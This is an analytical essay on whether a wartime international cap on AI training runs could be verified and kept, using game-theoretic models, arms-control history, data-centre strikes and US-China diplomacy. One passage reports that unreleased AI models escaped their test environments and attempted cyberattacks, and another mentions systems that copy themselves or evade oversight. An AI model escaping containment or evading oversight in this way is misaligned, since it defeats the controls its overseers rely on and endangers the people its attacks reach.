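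Before the rule could apply, someone had to decide that there was a war. Russia called its invasion a "special military operation". On 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, Ukraine asked Turkey to close the straits. Three days later Turkey's foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, described the fighting as a war, which brought the rule into effect. Turkey also asked countries that were not fighting to keep their warships away, which was more than the treaty required. According to Çavuşoğlu, Russia had asked to send four warships through and dropped the request when Turkey objected.

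Russia would have gained from an open passage. After Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022, Russia could not replace it with a large warship from another fleet. But Russia could not have broken the rule secretly, because its ships would have had to sail past Istanbul. Turkey is also a NATO member, so forcing a way through would have risked a much larger war.

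Turkey had its own reasons to apply the convention, which gives it control over the straits. Applying the rule even-handedly protected that control and helped Turkey stay on working terms with both Russia and Ukraine. Turkey turned away help for Ukraine too, saying in January 2024 that it would not let through two minehunting ships that Britain had given to the Ukrainian navy.

The closure shows that a stricter wartime rule can hold when a neutral country applies it at a place it physically controls. That is quite different from two enemies promising mutual restraint. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a country outside the war that could stop both sides from getting advanced chips or the machines that make them.

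Even then, the timing of the closure would matter. About two weeks before the invasion, while the peacetime rule still applied, six Russian landing ships sailed through the straits into the Black Sea. Turkey's later closure did not remove them, just as a wartime ban on chip sales would not remove the chips already running in either side's data centres.

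## Would limits on AI hold once a war began?

No neutral country controls AI development the way Turkey controls its straits, so two enemies would have to enforce a wartime limit on each other through reciprocity. The laws of war have held best when each side could see a breach, could respond in kind, could still respond after being struck first, and controlled the people who might break the rule. Limits on use, on training runs and on research meet these conditions to very different degrees.

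### Limits on how armies use AI

If a wartime rule required a human to approve each target, a state could seldom tell whether its enemy was following it. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) warn that AI systems can produce targets faster than people can properly check them. They also mention at least one documented case in which an AI-equipped drone "apparently" selected a target by itself. Outsiders can rarely be more certain than that, because a wrecked drone does not show whether anyone approved the strike.

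If one army stopped requiring human approval for attacks, its enemy could do the same that day, without any new equipment. Dropping the requirement first would also be unlikely to win the war, since it saves only a little time in each attack and the enemy can soon match it.

Governments would struggle to control compliance, because thousands of officers and drone crews could break the rule on their own, much as any soldier can kill a prisoner. The enemy would find it hard to tell these violations from government policy, so the rule would probably erode without either government deciding to abandon it. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons seems more likely to last, because few people control those weapons and neither government has much reason to hand the decision to a machine. But neither side could confirm that the other was keeping the promise.

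### Limits on training runs

Governments have much more control over large training runs. Nobody could start one on their own initiative, just as soldiers could not use poison gas unless their commanders supplied it. A state could also respond to an illegal run with one of its own, if it had enough spare chips.

Breaches would be harder to detect during a war. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras right away, while most of the technical methods that might replace such visits need years of research. They remain hopeful because access to a site can often make up for missing technology, but an enemy at war is likely to withdraw that access.

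Scher and Thiergart expect a government evading a ban to train across many sites at once, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each, instead of in one large, obvious data centre. They think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden buildings. Tracking suits peacetime, when customs officers and chipmakers can keep records together. It would help less with chips that had left the factory before the war began and that the army had since moved.

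Whether moving first would be decisive depends on how much time the enemy has to respond. An illegal training run gives no advantage on the day it starts, because engineers still have to finish the model, test it and put it to use, and the enemy can act in the meantime. Scher and colleagues concede that this might not be enough time under their draft treaty, which lets countries keep their chips. They estimate that if countries scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt superintelligence.

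### Limits on research

A ban on research would be the hardest of the three to keep in war. In peacetime, inspectors under the MIRI draft would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. That check would end when the inspectors left. Interviews and whistleblowers would also reveal less if AI models did much of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models able to automate AI development would require controls on running AI as well as on training it, and that those controls would be more invasive.

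A state that did discover its enemy's banned research could restart its own, but it would not know what the enemy had found or how long catching up would take. One good idea can make every chip a country owns more useful, and a government cannot fully control who has good ideas. A small team could break the ban with few chips, or an engineer could come across a better method while doing permitted work.

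That leaves limits on training runs as the best candidate for reciprocity, if the victim of a breach has enough time to find it and respond.

### How much time would the victim have?

Gan makes the most explicit attempt to measure that time. In Gan's model, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Each can keep to the pause or secretly advance, so each country has four possible outcomes.

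| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Its share of strategic control | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, cooperation: both pause | 10% | half | 2.5 |
| T, breakout: it advances and its rival never answers | 20% | all | 3.2 |
| R, race: both advance | 40% | half | 1.0 |
| S, waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 20% | none | 0.6 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a further value, Z, of 4, then subtracts 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. (T here is the whole payoff from a breakout, while in the earlier treaty example it was only the extra gain from cheating.) These numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

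Monitoring turns up proof of a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. After a breakout, the other country has a response window of w months in which a finding would still come in time. The chance that the cheat goes undetected for that long is e^(−mw). An undetected cheat gets T, while one caught in time gets only R, because its rival resumes development too. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

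e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R).

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so monitoring can deter a breakout even if it would catch only about a third of breakouts in time. Taking logarithms shows that m must be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)). ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and equals 0.383 with these values.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. If a rate of m costs each of them ηm, neither will accept more than it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most (C − R)/η. An agreement is possible only if

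ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27. The shortest workable window, which Gan calls the critical window, is then 0.383 × 27/1.5, or about 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, which leaves more time than the agreement needs. The gap in ability then stays fixed, but both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme would therefore close the gap faster if it started later, taking 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The time needed to catch up falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter the follower costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

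The same time limit on cooperation would apply under the wartime cap in the running example, which stops large training runs but leaves every chip in place. Small changes in the assumptions change that limit a lot. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's monitoring cost the agreement could never begin.

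### The same sums in wartime

Gan does not model war, so we put invented wartime values into Gan's formulas to see how war might change the result. In the table below, the first and third rows are Gan's own results, and we calculated the others from the invented values.

| Case | Window needed (months) | Last month the agreement could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's base values | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Control is worth twice as much | 8.9 | about 11 |
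| The follower expects only 40% of control | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| The follower expects 40%, and control is worth twice as much | 13.4 | never |
| Control is worth twice as much, and monitoring costs twice as much | 17.8 | never |

Control over a rival is presumably worth more when it would also settle a war. If Z rises from 4 to 8, a breakout is worth 6.4, cooperation 4.3 and a race 2.2. To deter a breakout, monitoring would have to catch half of all attempts in time, up from a third. But cooperation's advantage over a race also grows, from 1.5 to 2.1, so both countries would pay for more monitoring. The two effects partly cancel, and the window needed rises only to 8.9 months.

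Suppose the two countries began their pause in peace and war broke out in month 12. The follower could then catch up in 8.6 months, which is longer than the almost seven months left in the agreement, so cooperation would stop being worthwhile as soon as the war began.

If monitoring also became twice as expensive, the window would have to be 17.8 months, but only 12 are available even at the start. Gan finds that doubling the cost of monitoring would alone rule out an agreement, because the window would have to be 13.8 months even at peacetime stakes.

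War also changes what each side expects from a race. A country that expects to end up with 40% of control has less to lose from racing, and deterring it takes a window of about 11.2 months at Gan's base values. It is also less able to deter its enemy. A country that catches a breach will restart its own programme only if racing is worth more to it than waiting, which with Gan's values means it must expect more than a third of control. Below that share, its threat to restart is not credible, so its enemy can break out without fear of a response, however good the monitoring is.

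War makes cheating on the agreement more tempting, but it also makes the threat of retaliation easier to believe. If war doubles the value of control, a country will retaliate against a breach when it expects to get more than a sixth of control.

War might lengthen the response window too, because enemies would publish less and keep each other's scientists out, which would slow the spread of ideas. In Gan's main case, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and halving the speed of that spread would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. At the start of a pause, 14.9 months would be enough for every case in the table except the one with expensive monitoring. Espionage could undo some of the slowdown, and the leader could hardly know how much.

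Gan's model assumes that a temporary lead in AI is valuable in itself. In the main case, a follower that overtakes a paused leader gains only a temporary lead, because the leader has far more research capacity once it restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. The assumption is debatable in peacetime but fits war better, because a state at war could use a temporary lead at once.

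Other simplifications in Gan's model make the exact dates unreliable. Its monitors never raise a false alarm, and its countries do not meet again in later rounds. The direction of the result is more reliable, because it depends only on growing stocks of chips making a breakout faster and war making it more rewarding.

### Inspectors who could also be spies

Doubling the resources that monitoring uses up is a crude way to represent how war affects inspections. Gan counts only those resources and leaves out the danger of letting an enemy look around. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats that danger as the main obstacle to arms control.

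In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. An agreement requires the first state to be open enough that it would probably be caught if it cheated, but not so open that the second state would do better to use what it had learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, if the two states could safely inspect each other, they could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal any breach at once, so the second state would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

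War makes it much less likely that a state can reveal enough to reassure its enemy without endangering itself. Each state is more tempted to break the limits, so it has to reveal more to show that it is keeping them. But it can safely reveal less, because the enemy could use the information in an air raid that same night. Only in unusual circumstances could a state still reassure its enemy and stay safe.

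The same problem arose in Iraq, in a conflict short of full war, between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use these inspections to help overthrow it. The United States had good reason to insist on them, because Iraq had hidden parts of its programmes for years. The resulting doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to an invasion that an agreement might have prevented. This explanation depends partly on an interpretation of Saddam's motives, and Iraq did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of spying may not fully explain the obstruction.

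The great powers had similar trouble between the world wars. France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they might have exposed its own military weaknesses. But governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman conclude that limits are easiest to agree on when a state can check them from outside. They expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because warships are large physical objects and easier to tell apart from civilian technology.

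AI training is only partly visible to outsiders, who can find a large data centre as easily as a battleship but cannot see what its chips are doing. A stricter cap would also have to cover smaller sites, so it would depend more on inspectors during a war, when states would be least willing to admit them.

The inspectors would also see much more than training runs. Coe and Vaynman expect a state to resist inspections most when the limited activity shares a site with other secrets. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) describes how the Pentagon's networks run on the same commercial cloud that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. According to several news organisations, the American military used Anthropic's AI model Claude to identify targets and simulate battles during its strikes on Iran in 2026. The wartime cap would allow this use because Claude was already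 trained. But an enemy inspector checking for illegal training would have to enter buildings where permitted models were helping to choose targets in the inspector's own country.

A state that shut out monitors during a war might still be keeping the limits. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may shut out monitors before it arms, which warns its enemy but denies it fresh intelligence. In a war, a state that was keeping the limits would have just as strong a reason to shut them out. Its enemy would therefore learn very little from the decision, as the United States learned very little from Russia's decision to stop inspections under New START.

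In a 2026 book on when rivals accept inspections, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead governments that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. This could help explain how a treaty gets signed, or how inspectors return after a war. It is less helpful for explaining what governments would accept during the fighting, when the risk includes losing the inspected site.

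### Data centres have become targets

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that this was probably the first time a country had deliberately attacked data centres from the air. No outside party has confirmed whether the strikes disrupted any American military computing.

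Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres later that year. In October, Ukraine hit three of the six that belong to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Ukraine's government called this a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). One of the sites, in Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers that train Yandex's language model, according to Kanchwala's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not claim the strikes at first, but said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion".

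Russia will struggle to replace the American chips in those supercomputers (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal arguments both governments have offered for treating data centres as military targets.

These attacks weaken the case for a wartime cap in several ways. First, disclosing data centres to inspectors can help an attacker. The largest ones are enormous and immobile, and their locations are already known, so a government may lose little by declaring them. But inspectors also learn where the cooling and power equipment is, and an attacker can shut down a whole site by destroying some of the cooling units. Disclosure is riskier for smaller sites, because secrecy may be their only protection, and a stricter wartime cap would require governments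 to declare those sites.

The attacks also give governments that obey the limits a reason to act suspiciously. A state that fears drones will move its chips into smaller, scattered buildings, preferably secret ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that an illegal training project might look much the same. An enemy that noticed the chips moving would have to guess whether the state was breaking the limits or protecting its chips from attack.

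Finally, a state can answer a breach in kind only if it still has computing power. In terms of Gan's model, bombing a country's data centres lowers the share of control that country can expect from a race. If that share falls below the minimum, the country's threat to restart stops being credible. An enemy could therefore make its own breakout safer by destroying the country's chips first, as Germany destroyed Soviet aircraft in 1941.

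The Yandex strikes show that each side will answer an attack on its data centres with another, but this reciprocity has not kept either side's data centres safe. It may do so in time, once both have seen what they can lose. So far the exchange is more like the bombing of cities in the Second World War than the restraint over poison gas.

### Could fear of AI hold the limit in place?

Much of the pessimism above would matter less if governments feared, as Scher and colleagues do, that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it.

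Gan's formulas suggest that this fear could do a lot to sustain an agreement. In the worst case in the table, control is worth twice as much and monitoring costs twice as much. If both governments then raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30% for a lone breakout, and from 40% to 60% for a race, the window needed would fall from 17.8 months to 5.7. The agreement could last until about month 24, longer than Gan's original agreement does in peace.

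A government that feared the risk from breaking out enough would keep the limits without being watched. At Gan's peacetime stakes, breaking out is no better than cooperating once the government puts that risk at 34%, even if the enemy never responds. If war doubles the value of control, this threshold rises to 43%. For a country that expects to have half of the control under the agreement, the threshold never exceeds 55%, however much war raises the stakes.

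A losing country would need to fear a breakout much more before it preferred to keep the cap. If it expected only a tenth of control, it would have to put the risk of a breakout at about 75%. There are few clear cases from the twentieth century of a desperate losing country being the first to break a rule, but few of those rules limited anything that might have reversed a defeat.

Fear can also undermine the agreement by discouraging retaliation. With the same risks of 30% and 60% but peacetime stakes, a country that caught its rival cheating would get 0.5 by waiting and 0.4 by racing. It would therefore wait, and the rival could get 2.7 from a breakout instead of 2.5 from cooperation. The higher stakes of war raise the value of racing to 1.2, which makes the threat to retaliate credible again.

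Gan finds a similar problem in a scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe from the start. The leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after about six months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. At Gan's base monitoring cost, the agreement could work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

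The fear also has to extend to the systems that the cap forbids. A model trained just above the wartime limit in the running example would be smaller than many that both armies already use, and officers would have years of experience with models that helped them and did not escape. They might well believe that superintelligence could kill everyone and still see no such danger in the next training run. Scher and colleagues want conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution in peacetime, but a general who needs a better model soon could use it to argue that one more run would be safe.

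If one government adopted the higher risk estimates and the other kept Gan's original ones, deterring the second government would still require a window of 17.8 months in the worst case.

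## Why would a state sign, and which states would stay out?

A government can sign a wartime AI cap without being sure that its enemy would keep it. It may have several reasons to sign, but only some of them would still give it cause to comply once fighting began.

The most durable reason to sign is fear of a rushed system that nobody could control. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) expects the two countries to keep disagreeing about surveillance, censorship and military AI. But she thinks they could agree on catastrophic risks, because neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight. By September 2026, such worries had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

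Fear has persuaded governments to accept intrusive treaties before. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such beliefs led states to accept nuclear inspections they might otherwise have rejected as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

A government may also sign because it doesn't know who will be ahead when war comes. In the running example, both armies keep the models they already have, so the cap roughly freezes whatever lead exists on the first day of the war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state that is ahead gains 12 from the cap and the other loses 2. A government that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind would expect to gain 5. One that is certain it will be behind would expect to lose 2, and would have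 reason to put off signing until it catches up.

Some of the benefits come before any war. A government that believes its rival would not rush in a crisis has less reason to rush today. Since the stricter cap applies only in wartime, both governments could have this reassurance for years without giving up anything extra.

That also makes signing attractive to a government that intends to cheat. It gets the peacetime benefit, and if war comes it may gain an advantage over an enemy that is still complying. Finke expects damage to reputation to be the main deterrent against great powers breaking an AI treaty, unless they can switch off each other's chips. But a government fighting for survival may not care much about its reputation.

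### A test for signing

A simple formula shows which governments would find the bargain worthwhile. Let q be the chance of war with the rival while the treaty lasts, and h the chance that the rival would comply in that war. B is the treaty's benefit if peace holds, W is its benefit in a war where both sides comply, and L is the loss to a government that complies while its rival cheats. All three compare the treaty with having no treaty. A government that means to comply should sign if

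(1 − q)B + q[hW − (1 − h)L] ≥ 0.

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of compliance the government can accept from its rival:

h ≥ [L − B(1 − q)/q]/(W + L).

Suppose a state gains 1 from the agreement in peacetime (B) and 5 from mutual restraint in war (W), but loses 20 if its rival betrays it in war (L). The loss is much larger than the gain from mutual restraint because betrayal could lose it the war. A government that sees a 10% risk of war would then sign only if it thought its rival was at least 44% likely to comply. At a 30% risk, it would need to think compliance about 71% likely.

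The table also shows two variations. One halves W and L, as a less demanding wartime cap might. The other sets W at −2 to represent a government certain it would be behind when war came.

| Risk of war | Confidence needed, original values | Less demanding cap | Certain to be behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | none | 6% |
| 10% | 44% | 8% | 61% |
| 30% | 71% | 61% | 98% |
| 50% | 76% | 72% | would not sign |

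The states most exposed to war are therefore the hardest to recruit. The countries near Russia that left the landmine ban fit this pattern. By contrast, a government that put the risk of war below about 4.8% would sign under the original values even if it were certain its rival would betray it, so others could not tell from its signature whether it trusted that rival.

A treaty between two rivals cannot avoid this problem by recruiting only safe countries, because both would be fighting the same war. The formula also treats q and h as independent, but a crisis would probably change both. As war became more likely, each government would need more confidence in the other but would have reason to feel less.

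### Deep promises attract fewer members

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high rates of compliance with treaties are less impressive than they look, because many treaties ask for little that their members were not already doing. They used "depth" to mean how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs stronger enforcement. If states doubt the enforcement will work, the cautious ones have good reason to stay out.

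A wartime AI cap would be a very deep commitment for any state that might fight. Drafters could make it shallower, but the table suggests this would mostly attract states that are unlikely to go to war. Halving the stakes lowers the confidence needed from 44% to 8% for a state facing a 10% risk of war, but only from 71% to 61% for one facing a 30% risk.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons entirely and, like the landmine ban, prevents a state's withdrawal from taking effect while it is at war. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers object to the ban itself, so the withdrawal rule is probably not what keeps them out. Still, dozens of countries with no large data centres could similarly sign an AI treaty while the countries that mattered most stayed out.

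### Countries that have fought are slower to join

Wallace (2012), in *Regulating Conflict*, found that countries that had suffered in war tended to be slower to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their two 1977 protocols. His study covered ratifications up to the year 2000.

Wallace found that states that had fought more wars against other states in the previous decade were less likely to ratify the Conventions. A state near the 80th percentile for recent war was about 12 percentage points less likely to ratify in a given year than one near the 20th. That is a large difference, since a typical state had only a 14% chance of ratifying in any year, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to 18 points. Similarly, states with more experience of fighting insurgents were less likely to ratify the first protocol. For the second protocol, on civil wars, the estimate was too uncertain to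 establish an effect.

These results only partly support the signing test. The test depends on the risk of a future war, which researchers often estimate from a state's recent military disputes short of war. Wallace found no clear effect from those disputes, and he concludes that past wars shape these decisions more than current threats do. But recent disputes may be a poor measure of what governments feared. A government that has just fought a war may also have a more vivid idea of L, the loss from being the only side to obey the rules.

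Winning a war seems to have made states even more reluctant to join. Germany and Japan joined the Geneva Conventions soon after regaining their independence, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took several years longer. Wallace suggests that winners want to keep using the methods that worked for them. A country that believed AI had just won it a war would presumably be reluctant to accept a cap on AI for the same reason. But the link between victory and delay was clear only for the Conventions, not for either protocol.

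Wallace found that states with worse records under the laws of war were more likely to ratify the Geneva Conventions, though he treats this result as provisional. He found no such pattern for the protocols, where he had to use domestic repression as a substitute for wartime conduct. Some of the offenders may have sincerely wanted to do better, but we would also expect the Geneva result if some governments signed without intending to comply.

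Common-law countries, where judges have more freedom to interpret legal obligations, were slower to join both protocols. Their governments may have hesitated because they expected a court to hold them to the promise.

### Would signing show who can be trusted?

If only governments that meant to comply joined a treaty, each could infer from another's signature that it meant to comply. In 2005, the political scientist Jana von Stein asked how much treaties screen their members in this way and how much they change members' behavior. She studied a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's rules not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions.

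Countries that had accepted the commitment imposed fewer restrictions than countries that had not. But von Stein found that much of the difference came from the conditions that led countries to accept it, including some that researchers could not observe directly. After she accounted for those conditions, the commitment itself seemed to constrain governments very little. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a different statistical method still showed an effect. Their dispute is about monetary policy in peacetime, so neither finding applies directly to war.

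Screening would probably work badly for a wartime AI cap. Consider a government that plans to break the cap as soon as war begins. It cannot suffer the loss L, because it will never be the only side complying. If its rival cheats too, it is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty. If its rival complies, it gains some amount G. Its version of the test is

(1 − q)B + qhG ≥ 0,

which always holds. A small cost to its reputation would not change this as long as the expected gains were larger. An honest government facing a 30% risk of war, by contrast, might look at the same treaty and refuse.

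The treaty would therefore tend to attract cynical governments and safe ones, and turn away honest governments that felt threatened. Signing would be weak evidence that a rival meant to comply, so h might stay too low for those honest governments to join later.

### Easier exits and what they cost

Governments may accept a deeper commitment if they know they can withdraw from it. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau explored this idea in a 2010 study of withdrawal terms. Finke uses their data on 86 international agreements to help design exit terms for an AI treaty, assuming that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI. These countries may change their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other policy issues, so they will want a plausible way to leave. Finke argues that without one, a state that changed its mind would be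 more likely to break the treaty.

Finke proposes an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The notice period is based on Finke's scenario, in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. About seven in ten of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied require longer notice than this, and the MIRI draft requires three times as much.

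Finke does not discuss a separate wartime cap, but a four-month exit would greatly weaken one. A state could give notice on the first day of a war and lawfully resume large training runs four months later. In an eight-month war, which is longer than about half the wars in Morrow's data, the cap would apply for only the first half. If this halved both W and L, it would affect the signing test in the same way as the less demanding cap in the table, and more states would sign because the promise would cover less of the war.

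The five-year term creates a similar trade-off. A government that thought war was coming could refuse to renew, so the members most likely to need the wartime rule would be the first to leave.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke's precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and did not let anyone leave for about 14 years. Finke considers it relatively successful, although some members broke its terms and Japan eventually gave notice that it would leave. A treaty between the only two countries able to build the most capable systems might therefore do without an easy exit, provided both would still sign it.

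### Patient governments bargain harder

In 1998 Fearon pointed out that when governments expect to deal with each other far into the future, they have more reason to keep an agreement, but it can also be harder for them to reach one. The longer a deal will last, the more each government gains by holding out for better terms.

Suppose two governments are arguing over where to set a cap. If one settles now on its rival's terms, it gets a benefit of 1 a year, and if it gets its own terms, it gets 3. Holding out for a year means giving up this year's 1, but if the rival gives way by then, the government gains an extra 2 every year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.8, those extra gains are worth 8 today, so holding out is better than settling if the chance of the rival giving way is more than one in eight. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth only 2, so the chance must be better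 than even.

So the governments patient enough to keep an AI treaty also have the most reason to delay it. The delay could do harm, because both governments would keep training larger models while their diplomats argued. If a clear leader emerged before they finished negotiating, the delay could also remove one of the reasons to sign.

Fearon's argument also gives some reason for hope, because a government has little reason to bargain hard over the terms of a promise that it expects both sides to break. If Washington and Beijing argued for years over how a wartime cap should work, that would be some evidence that they expected it to bind them.

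### What Washington and Beijing want

The main question in the debate in late 2026 was who would be left behind. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most capable AI. Unreleased models had recently escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) recount in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Wagman thinks it was reasonable to ask whether the companies leading the race had commercial motives for slowing it, but that recent events made their concerns harder to dismiss.

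Beijing was suspicious of American calls to slow its AI development. China's foreign ministry said that American warnings would only disrupt efforts at global governance, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. The research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage. In *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who wanted to press on both aimed to contain China.

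Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A wartime cap that froze this lead would put China in the last column of the table, where a government facing a 30% risk of war needs to be almost certain that its rival will comply. A power that expected to overtake its rival before any war would have less reason to object to the cap, but China could not safely count on overtaking the United States when it signed.

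Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The country already had ways to apply pressure. Days before the Shenzhen summit, it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, as Business Standard reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

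An offer to ease that pressure would raise B, China's peacetime benefit from signing. Doubling B has the same effect on the signing test as halving both W and L. The offer could therefore persuade China to sign, but it would give China little reason to keep the cap during a war with the United States, because Washington would presumably cut off the chips again as soon as fighting began.

China publicly favours some kind of joint limits on AI. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said China and the United States should jointly install "guardrails and brakes" instead of engaging in an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He did not say what those brakes would be or whether they would apply in war. The risk of war between the two countries also came up at Shenzhen, where, according to Xinhua, Xi Jinping urged the United States to avoid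 major disruptions to relations over Taiwan.

The American position is less favourable to a treaty. At Shenzhen, Trump still opposed international regulation, although he accepted that AI had some bad elements to manage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week before the summit, Bessent said he expected narrower cooperation, in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

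The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government announcing an AI dialogue. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, while the MIRI draft uses the word for systems far beyond any human. Negotiators would have to settle that difference before agreeing on what a treaty covered.

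These positions fit the view in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks may be possible. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI is an example of this narrower cooperation. Even narrow limits on weapons can be hard to negotiate. A government that gave up autonomous weapons would risk helping any enemy that kept them. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, but the talks work by consensus, so a single unconvinced military power can block a treaty.

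Wagman proposes that the United States and China negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. Neither would have to accept a fixed position relative to the other, which might make the agreement easier for China to sign. But a country that was losing a war and rushing to catch up could be the first to show the warning signs, and would then have to slow down while its enemy did not.

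## Could such limits bring on an attack, or a rush before the war?

A wartime cap on AI training could do harm before any war begins, because governments would act in anticipation of it. A government that expects the cap to tighten soon might hurry to train models first, and one that expects its rival to cheat might bomb the rival's data centres before the rival can do so. A government that is ahead might start a small conflict to tighten the cap and preserve its lead. Any member might also attack a suspected cheat to enforce the agreement.

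Hurrying, or starting a conflict to freeze a lead, makes sense only if a state expects the cap to hold, while attacking a rival to stop it from breaking out makes sense only if the attacker expects the cap to fail. Making the cap more believable would therefore reduce the danger of a preemptive attack but increase the other two dangers.

### A rush before the freeze

Because the wartime cap in the running example does not restrict existing models, a government that expects war will want to finish its best models before the fighting starts.

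Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can either train a model this year that is worth 7 to it, or spend another year on safety tests and better methods and get a model worth 10. Without a wartime cap it should wait, because it could still train the better model if war came. With the cap, war would leave it with no new model. If p is the chance of war within the year, waiting is worth 10(1 − p), so the government should rush once p is above 30%.

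The cap would then have moved the rush from the war to the crisis before it. That might be an improvement, since inspectors would probably still be at work and engineers would have some time to find faults before the army used the model in battle.

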